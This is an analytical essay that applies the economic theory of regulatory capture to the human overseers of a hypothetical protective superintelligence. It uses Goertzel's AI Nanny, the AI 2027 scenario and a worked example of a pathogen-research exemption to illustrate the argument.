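# Regulatory Capture and the Overseers of a Protective AI

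## The protective AI, its overseers and what capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an interest group repeatedly steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The group is usually an industry, and the decisions are usually made by the agency that oversees it. Historians, economists and political scientists have looked for capture in the American bodies that regulated railways, airlines, radio, medicines and offshore oil. States, trade unions, campaigning movements and other outsiders with a shared stake in official decisions can attempt it too.

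The same worry applies to a public body that does not yet exist. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a superintelligent system, here called a guardian, that would be far more capable than any person and would protect humanity from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. If a guardian takes orders, the people who give them are its overseers. Interest groups might gradually win them over, as they are said to have won over ordinary regulators. Very little has been written about that possibility, so the evidence has to come from human agencies, and applying it to a guardian requires inference.

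### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and detailed version of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology, that this advance lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that humans are losing the ability to keep watch. He considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He also thought that building an AI to safely remake the world would be much harder than building a limited one to keep order in the meantime. He therefore proposed a caretaker that, like a nanny, would leave once the children had grown up.

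Goertzel imagined the caretaker as a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its programmers would fix its goals in advance. It would block technologies that threatened its work, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. It would also have strong inhibitions against rewriting its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal article by Goertzel, also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off runaway machine intelligence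 permanently.

This design has no overseers, but it still depends on people. The Nanny was to keep an open mind when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggested that it had misread its goals, and somebody would have to decide whose suggestions qualified. Goertzel also considered the worry that the developers might secretly program the machine to obey only them. He answered that rivals who suspected this might kidnap and torture the developers for the password, which gave the developers a reason not to try it, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the odds further. To the fear that the machine itself would become a tyrant, he replied that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. Even if he is right, the humans around the machine would be no less corruptible than before.

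Goertzel's more recent views lean further towards openness. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira introduces him as favouring decentralised development over control by a few corporations, governments or militaries.

### An obedient machine and the people who direct it

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, the United States builds a superintelligence that serves a small oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee happens to use its power in ways that are largely good for the world, but the AI Futures Project later described this extreme concentration of power as a less than desirable part of that ending. Its newest proposal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to spread power across more companies and countries.

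From here on, the guardian follows the committee model, with the generous assumption that it obeys its overseers faithfully. This sets aside the technical problem of alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and leaves the people who direct the AI as the weak point. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that once an AI answers to many people with conflicting objectives, alignment becomes a question of institutional design and power. A system that serves its shareholders perfectly may serve everyone else badly. Similarly, an obedient guardian would do whatever its overseers wanted, including things somebody else had persuaded them to want.

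They would have plenty to decide. A mandate, meaning the stated purpose and limits within which overseers may direct the guardian, cannot settle every case in advance. At the least, the overseers would decide:

- what counts as a threat, since a rule against "catastrophic" technology leaves open whether a given virus, chip or AI model falls under it;
- who gets an exemption from a ban;
- what the guardian enforces first, and so who can carry on undisturbed for another year;
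- who may use the guardian's abilities, which could presumably design a profitable drug as easily as a defence against a plague;
- what the guardian publishes and what it keeps secret.

### Twelve firms and a pathogen ban

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the guardian enforces a worldwide ban on dangerous pathogen research, and twelve biotechnology firms ask the overseers to exempt one line of work. The exemption is worth $12 billion to the firms, or $1 billion each if they share it equally. There is a 10% chance that the work is unsafe and will cost the world's 8 billion people $80 billion, or $10 each, and a 90% chance that it is safe and will cost them nothing.

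The expected cost to the public is a tenth of $80 billion, or $8 billion. That is less than the firms' $12 billion gain, so overseers who know only the 10% figure, and who simply add up gains and losses, could defend granting the exemption. Above a 15% chance of danger, the expected cost exceeds the gain. Overseers who are certain the work is unsafe have no such defence, because they would be costing the world $80 billion to earn the firms $12 billion, a net loss of $68 billion. Whether the exemption serves the public therefore depends heavily on what the overseers know when they grant it.

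Adding up dollars is a crude measure of the public interest, because the people who bear the risk get none of the profit and the main harm from an escaped pathogen is loss of life. A stricter standard might refuse the exemption even at 10%. The dollar measure is still useful because anyone can check a decision against it.

### Defining capture

The most careful definition of regulatory capture is in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define regulation as captured when, in law or in application, it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the intent and action of the industry itself. They use "industry" as shorthand and accept that unions or activists could capture regulation too.

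Capture would require the twelve firms to keep winning renewals, wider exemptions and gentler inspections. One bad exemption would not be enough. It also depends on the firms' intent, not the overseer's. An overseer who sincerely believes that the exemptions are good for the world may still be captured, if the firms set out to instil that belief for their own benefit and the public is worse off for it.

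The hard part of showing capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest definite enough for others to prove it wrong, but they leave open whether that account should rest on the repeated choices of democratic majorities or on welfare economics. Carpenter, in an article republished by ProMarket, suggests one practical yardstick, the statute that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. A guardian's mandate could also serve as a yardstick, but only if no interest group helped distort it when it was written, since Carpenter and Moss count the capture of a law as capture, as well as the capture of the agency that applies it. People would not readily agree on what the mandate should contain, either. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17 interviews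 with AI policy experts about the proper goals of regulating AI produced 14 different goals.

The same study reduces the definition to a two-part test. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from the industry's influence on policymakers. Carpenter and Moss add a standard of proof: the accuser should show that policy shifted towards the group, and that the group's deliberate efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

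Philip Wallach, who reviewed their book, doubts that any real case meets this standard without controversy. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he points out that Carpenter and Moss themselves struggle to prove capture even in their best candidate, the board that once regulated American airlines. He also complains that the word lets people question an agency's good faith without showing what is wrong with its policy. His warning is fair, because anyone who lost a decision before a guardian's overseers would be tempted to call them captured. The best protection against loose accusations is to insist on both parts of the test.

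Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the lowest net benefit at which the regulation is still worth having. Capture is weak when B − K − C is above η and strong when it is below. When capture is strong, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it outright.

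Under the formula, capture of a guardian could do very large harm and still count as weak. Suppose the guardian's protection is worth $1 trillion a year after costs, and η is zero. If captured decisions cost the world $68 billion a year, the net benefit would still be $932 billion, so the capture would count as weak. It would no longer count as weak if an exemption let through a catastrophe of the kind the guardian was there to prevent.

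### What capture is not

Several other failures look like capture from a distance, and the twelve firms can supply a test case for each.

If a firm pays an overseer for one favourable vote, that is a crime but not capture, which involves repeatedly steering policy. If the payments continue and the decisions follow them, the bribes have become a means of capture. Capture can also happen without bribes. Moss and Carpenter think that outright purchase is the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a job, are far more typical. Bribery can also occur at an agency whose policy has other causes. According to a study Wallach cites, some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, did take bribes, but the agency's preference for energy production rested on a broad public consensus.

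In a coup, the firms' agents replace the officials who oversee the guardian, seize its controls and order it to ignore the ban. Goertzel's secret override is one example, and the company chief who uses AI to become a dictator is another. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such a dictatorship at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. In capture, the firms sway the overseers, who keep their posts. The mandate stays in force, and the guardian goes on obeying lawful orders.

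An honest error fails the second part of the test. If the overseers misread a laboratory result and grant the exemption because they think the work is safe, with no pressure from any firm, it is not capture, even if the firms profit and the public suffers. Carpenter and Moss stress that an industry can gain from a regulation through mistakes or coincidence, or as a by-product of rules that serve the public well.

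Political control is harder to separate from capture. A government might win an election on an open promise to loosen the pathogen ban, then instruct the overseers to do so. This would please the firms, but voters would have chosen the policy and could reverse it. Wallach describes research on American mine safety that found something similar. Enforcement shifted as administrations changed, which the researchers called "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". An election does not rule out capture, since firms can capture legislators too. A guardian would also protect the whole world, and most people cannot vote in any one country's elections.

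The remaining case is legitimate advice. The firms hand over genuine containment data, independent laboratories confirm it, and the estimated chance of danger falls from 10% to 1%. The expected cost is now $0.8 billion against a gain of $12 billion, so the overseers grant the exemption. The firms' influence has improved the decision. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this kind desirable because regulators need companies' technical knowledge. But a good argument and a captured official can produce the same decision, which makes it hard for an outside observer to tell them apart. Wallach criticises one study of federal rulemaking for inferring capture from industry's success without distinguishing the two.

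### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting capture of a guardian's overseers rests on four premises.

1. *The overseers' decisions are worth a great deal to some groups.* The pathogen exemption alone is worth $1 billion to each of the twelve firms, and it is one ruling among many.

2. *Those groups organise better than the public does.* Twelve firms can meet in one room. The 8 billion people on the other side stand to lose $10 each if the work is unsafe, and hardly any of them would find it worth a day's effort to object. The economist George Stigler built an influential theory of regulation on unequal stakes of this sort.

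3. *They have ways to sway overseers.* Wei and colleagues sort the direct methods into taking part in the policy process, shaping officials' incentives, controlling or flooding the information they rely on, and drawing on shared identity, status and personal relationships. Groups can also work at one remove, through academics, think tanks and the press.

4. *The public cannot see or correct the result in time.* AI 2027 predicts that as superintelligence approaches, ordinary people will probably not know what the best systems can do, which leaves little check on the small group making the pivotal decisions. Overseers who control what the guardian publishes could widen that gap. And a correction that arrives after a pathogen has escaped is of limited use.

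The argument needs all four premises. If the exemptions were worth little, nobody would spend money pursuing them. If the public were as well organised as the firms, it could push back just as hard. If nobody could sway the overseers, the firms' money would be useless. And if outsiders could spot a bad exemption within days and reverse it before any harm was done, the firms would gain little by winning it. Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that the overseers would face steady pressure, not how far they would give way to it.

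## Why organised groups outweigh the public

For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed that governments regulated industries to correct market failures such as monopoly or pollution. By the 1960s, the evidence seemed to conflict with this view. As Baily recounts in *Summary of the Papers* (1989), price regulation had raised prices in industries with many small competitors, such as trucking, and had failed to lower them in monopolies such as public utilities. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked why such regulation lasted when it did so little for the public.

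In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as a good that organised groups demand and politicians supply in return for support. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He considered rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, to be exceptions.

### What an industry can get from the state

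Even the most powerful citizen lacks the state's power to coerce. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power, and the overseers of a protective AI could offer something similar to each.

| Benefit | An example from Stigler | What a guardian's overseers might grant |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | "Air mail" payments of $1.5 billion to American airlines up to 1968, even to airlines that carried no mail | Free use of the guardian to design a firm's next drug |
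| Control of entry | The Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to allow a single new trunk airline after 1938 | An exemption from the pathogen ban for the twelve existing firms only |
| Action against substitutes | Butter producers' wish to suppress margarine | A ruling that a rival's safer method is itself a catastrophic threat |
| Price-fixing | A ban on paying interest on current accounts | A "safety" limit on the output of AI chips, which would keep their price high |

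An industry seeking government help may not want cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers. If the government paid oil refiners a subsidy, new refiners would open to collect it, and the existing ones would have to share. Stigler used this to explain why the United States limited oil imports instead. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He expected an industry to prefer cash only where newcomers could do little to increase supply.

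The twelve firms would make the same calculation. A subsidy of $12 billion gives each of them $1 billion, but if twelve more firms start up to claim a share, each gets $500 million. New firms could not claim a share of an exemption that names only the existing twelve. The exemption is also worth more to the twelve than an end to the ban, which would let anyone compete. Captured overseers might therefore have the guardian enforce the ban very strictly against everyone except the twelve.

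Such controls usually have a respectable purpose. In Australia, agreements between the government and the Pharmacy Guild, which represents pharmacy owners, restrict where new pharmacies may open. The official aim is to spread pharmacies sensibly around the country. *An evaluation of the Australian Community Pharmacy Agreement* (2023) points out that the rules also protect the Guild's members from new rivals.

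Stigler did not expect an industry to get everything it wanted from regulation. Small firms have political influence too, so they get more under regulation than they would in a market. Under the first oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedures also cause costly delays. Outsiders get a say as well, as when towns stop a railway from closing a line that loses money.

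### Why the losers stay at home

Stigler thought that an informed public voting directly on the oil quotas would have rejected them. But voters choose representatives every few years, on all issues at once, and gain almost nothing by studying any one issue. The economist Anthony Downs developed this idea and called it rational ignorance. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back a rival. The people harmed by those favours do little to offset this, because few of them will base their vote on an oil quota or an unnecessary navy shipyard.

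The industry offers politicians votes and resources in exchange for favourable regulation. Campaign contributions are the familiar form, but Stigler suspected subtler ones. He guessed that so many politicians were lawyers because any company can hire a politician's law firm, but would have to bribe a politician who was a physician. Overseers appointed by governments would have no campaigns to fund, so the twelve firms would have to pressure those governments or find something else the overseers wanted.

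Much of this rests on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Olson had set out the difficulties of collective action six years before Stigler's article. People who each lose a little have little reason to organise, even when their total loss is large.

One person facing the pathogen exemption has a 10% chance of losing $10. That expected loss of $1 would not justify an afternoon's protest, even if the protest were certain to succeed. If other people stop the exemption, those who stayed at home are as safe as those who protested. One cent from each of the world's 8 billion people would pay for an $80 million campaign, but collecting it would cost far more than a cent per person.

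A firm, by contrast, stands to gain $1 billion from the exemption. If a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of winning it by ten percentage points, the campaign would be worth $100 million to that firm, which would pay for all of it even if the other eleven contributed nothing. The firms also have a free-rider problem, since the exemption covers all twelve no matter who pays. No single firm would spend $3 billion to gain $1 billion, but an equal split would cost each firm $250 million, and in a group of twelve everyone can see who has not paid.

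*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to large technology companies, which have far more at stake in a technology law than any single voter. The public's stake is also harder to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies lobby against the costs of data-protection law, which appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for its benefits, which do not. Preventing a plague would be a similarly unrecorded benefit.

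The public does sometimes organise, despite this arithmetic. Greenpeace and the Sierra Club have influenced American environmental rules, and their members evidently care about more than their own $10. According to ProMarket, Peltzman, the economist who did most to extend Stigler's theory, admits that it has no role for such groups. Stigler conceded that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He suggested only as a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can put more into a campaign.

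### Officials who give way only in part

The legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out early on that regulators do not give organised producers everything they ask for, as they would if producers simply outbid everyone else. Before the government created Amtrak, for instance, regulators made American railways run passenger trains that the companies were anxious to drop.

Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, built this into the theory in 1976. His official wants as much political support as possible and can get it from both sides. Let p be the price the official sets, π the industry's profit at that price, and M the official's total support. Support rises with profit, because the industry is grateful, and falls with price, because buyers are not. The official does best at the price where

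(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support the official would gain from the industry by raising the price slightly further, and the right side is the support the official would lose among buyers. The official keeps raising the price as long as the left side is larger.

The industry therefore never quite gets the price it would choose. At the price that maximises profit, one more cent adds nothing to profit, so it wins the official no more support from the industry. Buyers still resent that cent, so the official sets a lower price. In Baily's summary, loss-making passenger trains fit this pattern. Some voters valued them, and the railways accepted them from politicians who favoured other regulations the railways wanted.

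A toy version shows how this could work for the pathogen exemption. Let x be the share of the exemption that the overseers grant, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it, and let w be the weight of public opposition. The overseers' support is

2√x − wx

The first term is the firms' gratitude, which grows at a rate of 1/√x and so slows as the grant widens. The second is the public's anger, which grows at a constant rate w. Support peaks where the two rates are equal, 1/√x = w, which gives x = 1/w².

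At w = 2, support is highest when one quarter of the exemption is granted. Support is then 0.5, compared with zero for granting all or none of it. If the money divides in proportion, the firms gain $3 billion instead of $12 billion, and the expected cost to the public at a 10% chance of danger is $2 billion. Halving the opposition to w = 1 raises the best share to the whole exemption, four times as much.

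The danger of the work is not a term in this formula, so it matters only if it changes w. If the chance of danger rose from 10% to certainty but nobody outside the overseers' office found out, w would not change and the exemption would remain. The firms therefore have a strong interest in keeping the public uninformed, and overseers can do that by withholding the guardian's findings.

Because the formula uses a square root, the firms always get part of the exemption, even at w = 10, where they get 1%. A different curve could leave them with nothing. A partial concession is less reassuring for pathogens than for prices, because a single badly run laboratory may be enough to start a pandemic, whereas buyers who face a quarter of a price rise lose roughly a quarter as much.

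### When the losers push back

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, modelled regulation in 1983 as a contest between pressure groups. His main addition was the effect of deadweight loss, the amount by which a regulation takes more from the losers than it gives to the winners. As this loss grows, the losers' incentive to resist the regulation grows faster than the winners' incentive to push for it. In Baily's account of the argument, officials must at some point protect the losers or lose office.

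If the pathogen work is certain to be unsafe, the exemption costs the public $80 billion and gains the firms $12 billion, a deadweight loss of $68 billion. The firms would spend at most $12 billion to win the exemption, while the public could spend almost $80 billion to stop it and still come out ahead. By Becker's logic, the worst exemptions should therefore be the hardest to get. But the public's loss is spread across 8 billion people, who may not know about the danger and cannot easily pool their money if they do.

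Other organised groups, such as insurers that would have to pay for a pandemic, might do some of the public's lobbying. Overseers of a powerful AI would hear from many such groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central American AI regulator would face pressure from education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, which are all threatened by AI and include some of the country's most powerful lobbies. These groups would resist favours to AI companies, but they would also want favours for themselves. For example, a biotechnology firm that lobbied against an exemption for its competitors might only want to be included in it.

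### Stigler's trucks and licences

Stigler tested his theory twice on historical American data. The first test concerned trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Stigler expected looser weight limits in states where farms had many trucks, because farmers were powerful. He also expected them where rail freight travelled long distances, because trucks competed poorly on long hauls and the railways would object less, and where roads could bear heavier trucks.

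For four-wheel trucks, in 48 states, all three factors worked in the expected direction and were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern. Together they accounted for half of the variation between states. Each additional 100 miles in a state's average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, in 46 states, the same factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and road quality was not significant, although Stigler wrote without qualification that all three factors were. He also had some more direct evidence of the railways' influence. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

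The second test examined when each state first regulated entry into eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large, and so had many votes, and if its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Several of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. The two factors explained at most 33% of the variation between states, for veterinarians, and less than 1% for embalmers.

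When Stigler pooled the occupations, members' concentration in cities had a clear effect. Other things equal, an occupation based entirely in large cities would have gained regulation about 12 years before one with no members there. An occupation's size had no significant effect. These results give little support to the idea that politicians count votes, but they fit Olson's argument fairly well, since ease of organising seems to have mattered more than numbers.

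Stigler also found that members of licensed professions earned more in 1960, averaging $8,741 against $5,768 in unlicensed ones. But licensing may itself have raised those incomes, and he only assumed that the gap existed before licensing. He called the results of the state-by-state licensing test "not robust" and said the comparison between professions added only a "modicum" of support.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter raised a more basic objection, which Carrigan and Coglianese set out. Stigler had shown that the rules matched certain private interests, but not that those interests had caused them. A regulator who cared only about the public could have produced the same figures. States with long rail hauls may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people and a higher weight limit makes sense. Licensing may have come first to cities and large occupations because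 they had more customers who needed protection from bad practitioners.

Carpenter thinks this was more than a slip. He quotes a passage from 1975 in which Stigler argued that the intended effects of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Carpenter calls this principle logically incorrect and offers a counterexample from his own work on drug approval, in which a perfectly neutral regulator tends to favour older firms because it has more data about them. The guardian's overseers might likewise, out of honest caution, renew the exemption for twelve firms with ten clean years behind them and refuse a newcomer. From outside, that would look just like the entry control Stigler described.

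### Deregulation, and rules that industry fought

Cass Sunstein, who supervised American federal rulemaking from 2009 to 2012, rejects the claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, he calls it "a kind of fairy tale". Carmakers strenuously opposed a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, and the government imposed it anyway. In Sunstein's experience, officials mostly issue rules because they believe the rules will do more good than harm. He is a former official describing officials, and he accepts that their beliefs may rest on partial information, but the camera rule is hard to explain as a favour to carmakers.

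The theory was already hard to reconcile with events in the United States. During the 1970s the country adopted sweeping rules on pollution, worker safety and consumer products, which the affected industries resisted. From the late 1970s it dismantled much of the older regulation of prices and entry in trucking, railways, airlines and telecommunications. If firms had acquired the older rules for their own benefit, it is not obvious why they would lose them.

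Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, addressed the second problem by arguing that the theory can predict deregulation too, because a group will stop defending a regulation that no longer benefits it. Banking was one of his better cases. Limits on the interest banks could offer did banks little harm while market rates were low. When rates rose, savers moved their money to unregulated institutions that paid several percentage points more, and by 1982 the limits had gone. Peltzman judged that railways, airlines and stockbroking also fitted the theory.

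Trucking did not fit Peltzman's theory, because regulation was giving unionised drivers a wage premium of more than 30%, which was still growing when deregulation came. Peltzman preferred the public-interest explanation for long-distance telephone calls, since microwave technology had removed the case for a monopoly. Roger Noll and Michael Levine, two economists who discussed the paper, also doubted some of the cases he thought the theory explained. According to Baily, they contended that the railways had been losing money for years before deregulation, and that the rewards of regulation in airlines and telecommunications were rising. If they were right, the theory's timing was wrong in several of its main cases.

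Peltzman had seen the trucking lobby at work in 1971, when he was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers. The Council was trying to open trucking and railways to more competition. As he recalls in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives called a meeting and told the Council to stop. Most of the 435 members had some truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union in their districts, and the lobbying had frightened many of them. The shippers, who stood to gain from cheaper freight, were not lobbying for the change, and the project ended.

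The House leader, Gerald Ford, became president a few years later and made transport deregulation his council's highest priority. Within five years, everything on the 1971 agenda was law. Peltzman attributes this to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the collapse of a large railway, which was costing Congress billions of dollars. He adds that the truckers' lobby had almost fallen apart by the end of those five years. The rising cost of the old system fits Becker's theory, but the system had been inefficient for many years before that.

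The theory has more trouble explaining rules that industries fought. In a later essay, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman concedes that Stigler's picture of the captured regulator is "overstated but highly provocative". Public opinion may partly explain where the theory went wrong. In *Public Opinion about Regulation*, Peltzman (2022) used surveys going back to the 1970s and found that Americans want less regulation in general and distrust regulators, yet support environmental regulation. In the toy model, w can be high when enough people care about an issue, even if none of them has much money at stake.

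Peltzman still defends a narrower claim, which separates the creation of a regulation from its operation. Industry often opposes a new regulator, and often loses. Once the regulator exists, the public's attention moves elsewhere, but the firms deal with its decisions every week and usually come to play a prominent part in what it does. The existing policy then gains defenders, even if it began as an honest mistake. The economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of American firefighters, whose numbers rose by 54% between 1987 and 2017 while the number of fires fell by 43%. He blames the original policy on officials who did not understand the data, and says the firefighters' unions made it impossible to reverse.

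European data-protection law shows how a rule meant for the public can come to suit large firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports research finding that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1%, with smaller firms bearing a disproportionate share, and that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect in 2018. These effects don't prove capture, because large firms can afford compliance staff whether or not they helped draft the law. Carpenter's warning about deducing intentions from effects applies here too. But large firms' advantage under the law gives them a reason to defend it against simplification.

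After a bad pandemic, frightened governments could therefore impose the pathogen ban over the objections of the twelve biotechnology firms and allow no exemptions. Ten years later, with no new outbreak, most people would have stopped thinking about the ban, but the firms' lawyers would still be meeting the overseers every month.

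## Overseers who withhold evidence

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker all described officials who trade decisions for support, but officials can also trade their silence. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a legislature that makes the decisions but depends on an agency for the facts, and a firm that may pay the agency to keep those facts quiet. It builds on Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), about how coalitions inside an organisation reduce communication within it. When Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (*Jean Tirole*, 2014) counted the modelling of capture among the most significant advances in his work on regulation.

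### A firm, an agency and a legislature

A town's only water company might have costs of either $96 million or $100 million a year before it finds any savings, depending on the ground its pipes run through. The company knows which, but the legislature that pays it does not. Because the town needs water, the legislature has to pay enough to keep a high-cost company running. A low-cost company can then pose as a high-cost one and keep much of the difference. Economists call this gain an information rent.

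The agency's job is to find out the truth. With probability p its search turns up proof of the company's costs, and otherwise it finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the proof is "hard", meaning that the legislature can verify it on sight. The agency can therefore hide evidence, by claiming that the search failed, but it cannot forge any. Events run in this order:

1. The company learns its costs. The agency learns what its search has turned up, and the company knows what that is.
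2. The legislature announces how it will pay the company and the agency. The payments can depend on the company's final costs, its output and the agency's report.
3. The company and the agency may strike a side deal.
4. The agency reports, the company produces, and the legislature pays.

The company will pay to suppress only proof that its costs are low, because that proof would eliminate its rent. Proof of high costs does it no harm, since it only confirms that the job is difficult.

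In the guardian's case, the twelve biotechnology firms correspond to the company, the overseers to the agency, and the public, or the governments acting for it, to the legislature. The hidden fact is whether the pathogen work is safe. Without evidence, the public puts the danger at 10% and allows the exemption. Suppose the guardian establishes that the work is certain to be unsafe. If the overseers publish this, the firms lose the exemption. If they instead report that the inquiry was inconclusive, the firms gain $12 billion and the world loses $80 billion.

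### The price of silence

A group can pay an official with any kind of favour, such as a lucrative job, but the favour usually costs the group more than it is worth to the official. Laffont and Tirole assume that passing $1 of value to the agency costs the group $(1 + λ). The λ covers the risk of prosecution, officials' preference for cash over the same amount spent on entertaining them, any discomfort they feel about betraying the public, and the group's own organising costs.

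If a group's stake in silence is Δ, it will spend at most Δ, and the official will receive at most

Δ / (1 + λ)

To keep the official honest, the legislature must make publishing the evidence worth at least that much more than hiding it. The legislature has no reason to pay more, since the money comes from taxes.

For the pathogen exemption, the firms' stake, Δ, is $12 billion. If λ is 3, every dollar that reaches the overseers costs the firms $4, so the firms can deliver at most $3 billion. The public must reward the overseers with at least that much for publishing the finding. Cutting the firms' stake to $2 billion would lower the reward to $0.5 billion. Stricter bribery laws, or a guardian able to spot secret payments, would also lower it by raising λ. But with the stake still at $12 billion, λ would have to rise from 3 to 23 to lower the reward to $0.5 billion.

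In theory, even the $3 billion reward is worth paying. Laffont and Tirole treat it as a transfer from taxpayers to officials, so its cost to society is the damage done by the extra taxes. They put that damage at about 30 cents per dollar in the United States, or $0.9 billion here. Suppressing the finding would cause a net loss of $68 billion. The reward is also paid only if the work proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance. Even so, it is hard to imagine voters agreeing to pay a handful of officials $3 billion for reporting an AI's finding.

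### Making silence worth less

The legislature in the model does pay a reward, but it also shrinks the rent, so that the reward can be smaller. It does this by going easier on the high-cost company. Let e be the savings, in millions of dollars, that it demands from a company claiming high costs, and let ψ(e) be what those savings cost the managers in effort. A low-cost company posing as a high-cost one starts $4 million ahead, so it can hit the same target with $4 million less in savings. Its rent is

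ψ(e) − ψ(e − 4)

Suppose ψ(e) = e²/20. If the legislature demands $10 million in savings, which is the efficient amount, the rent is 5 − 1.8, or $3.2 million. If it demands only $6 million, the rent is 1.8 − 0.2, or $1.6 million. The easier target halves what the company gains from the overseer's silence. But whenever the company's costs really are high, the town gives up $4 million in savings to spare the managers $3.2 million worth of effort, a net loss of $0.8 million.

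Protection against capture can therefore look like slack regulation. The company works less hard and prices are higher, but nobody offers a bribe because the legislature has made bribery unprofitable. Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg" and regard the rules against it as the larger, hidden part. A clean record among a guardian's overseers would not show that firms had stopped trying to capture them, and a clumsy rule might be there to prevent capture.

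The public could shrink the firms' stake in the pathogen exemption by licensing only a sixth of the work, which would cut their gain from $12 billion to $2 billion. But if the work turned out to be safe, the world would forgo the other $10 billion. A $10 billion levy on the profits would waste less, but it would give the governments that collect it their own stake in keeping the exemption.

In a variant of the model, a firm serves two groups of customers, one cheaper to serve than the other, and only the firm and its customers know which group is cheaper. The group that costs more to serve would gain by paying the firm to lie. If the difference in cost is small, the legislature does best to set the same price for everyone, so that neither group has a stake in lying.

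If the legislature can do without the product, it can also refuse to deal with high-cost firms, so that a firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. This option becomes more attractive as bribery gets easier. The guardian's equivalent is a ban with no exemptions, which would be expensive. With honest overseers, the exempted work goes ahead only if it is safe, and the expected gain is 90% of $12 billion, or $10.8 billion. With overseers who hide every bad finding, the work always goes ahead, and the expected gain falls to $4 billion. A flat ban gains nothing, so in dollars it is worse than captured overseers, though anyone who gives deaths more weight than dollars might still prefer it.

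### Who gains from silence

Stigler's theory suggests that influence goes to whichever group will pay the most. Laffont and Tirole found that it also depends on what the group wants. In their model, the agency can only help a group by hiding evidence, so it has nothing to offer a group that wants the evidence disclosed.

Consumers in the model want high output and low prices, which require a well-informed legislature, so they have no influence even if they organise. The agency might threaten to hide its evidence unless they pay, but it would lose its reward if it hid the evidence, so consumers can safely ignore the threat unless the agency has a reputation for carrying out such threats. Environmentalists have influence where pollution comes with production, because they want low output, which a poorly informed legislature will choose. Where the question is how much pollution a firm should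 clean up, they want a well-informed legislature and so have no influence.

The public can therefore easily weaken the twelve firms by changing what happens when there is no evidence. If no exemption is granted without published proof of safety, the firms gain nothing by suppressing proof of danger. When the work is safe, they will demand publication themselves. The drawback is that safe work stays banned whenever the inquiry really is inconclusive. The rule also gives opponents of the research a reason to want proof of safety hidden.

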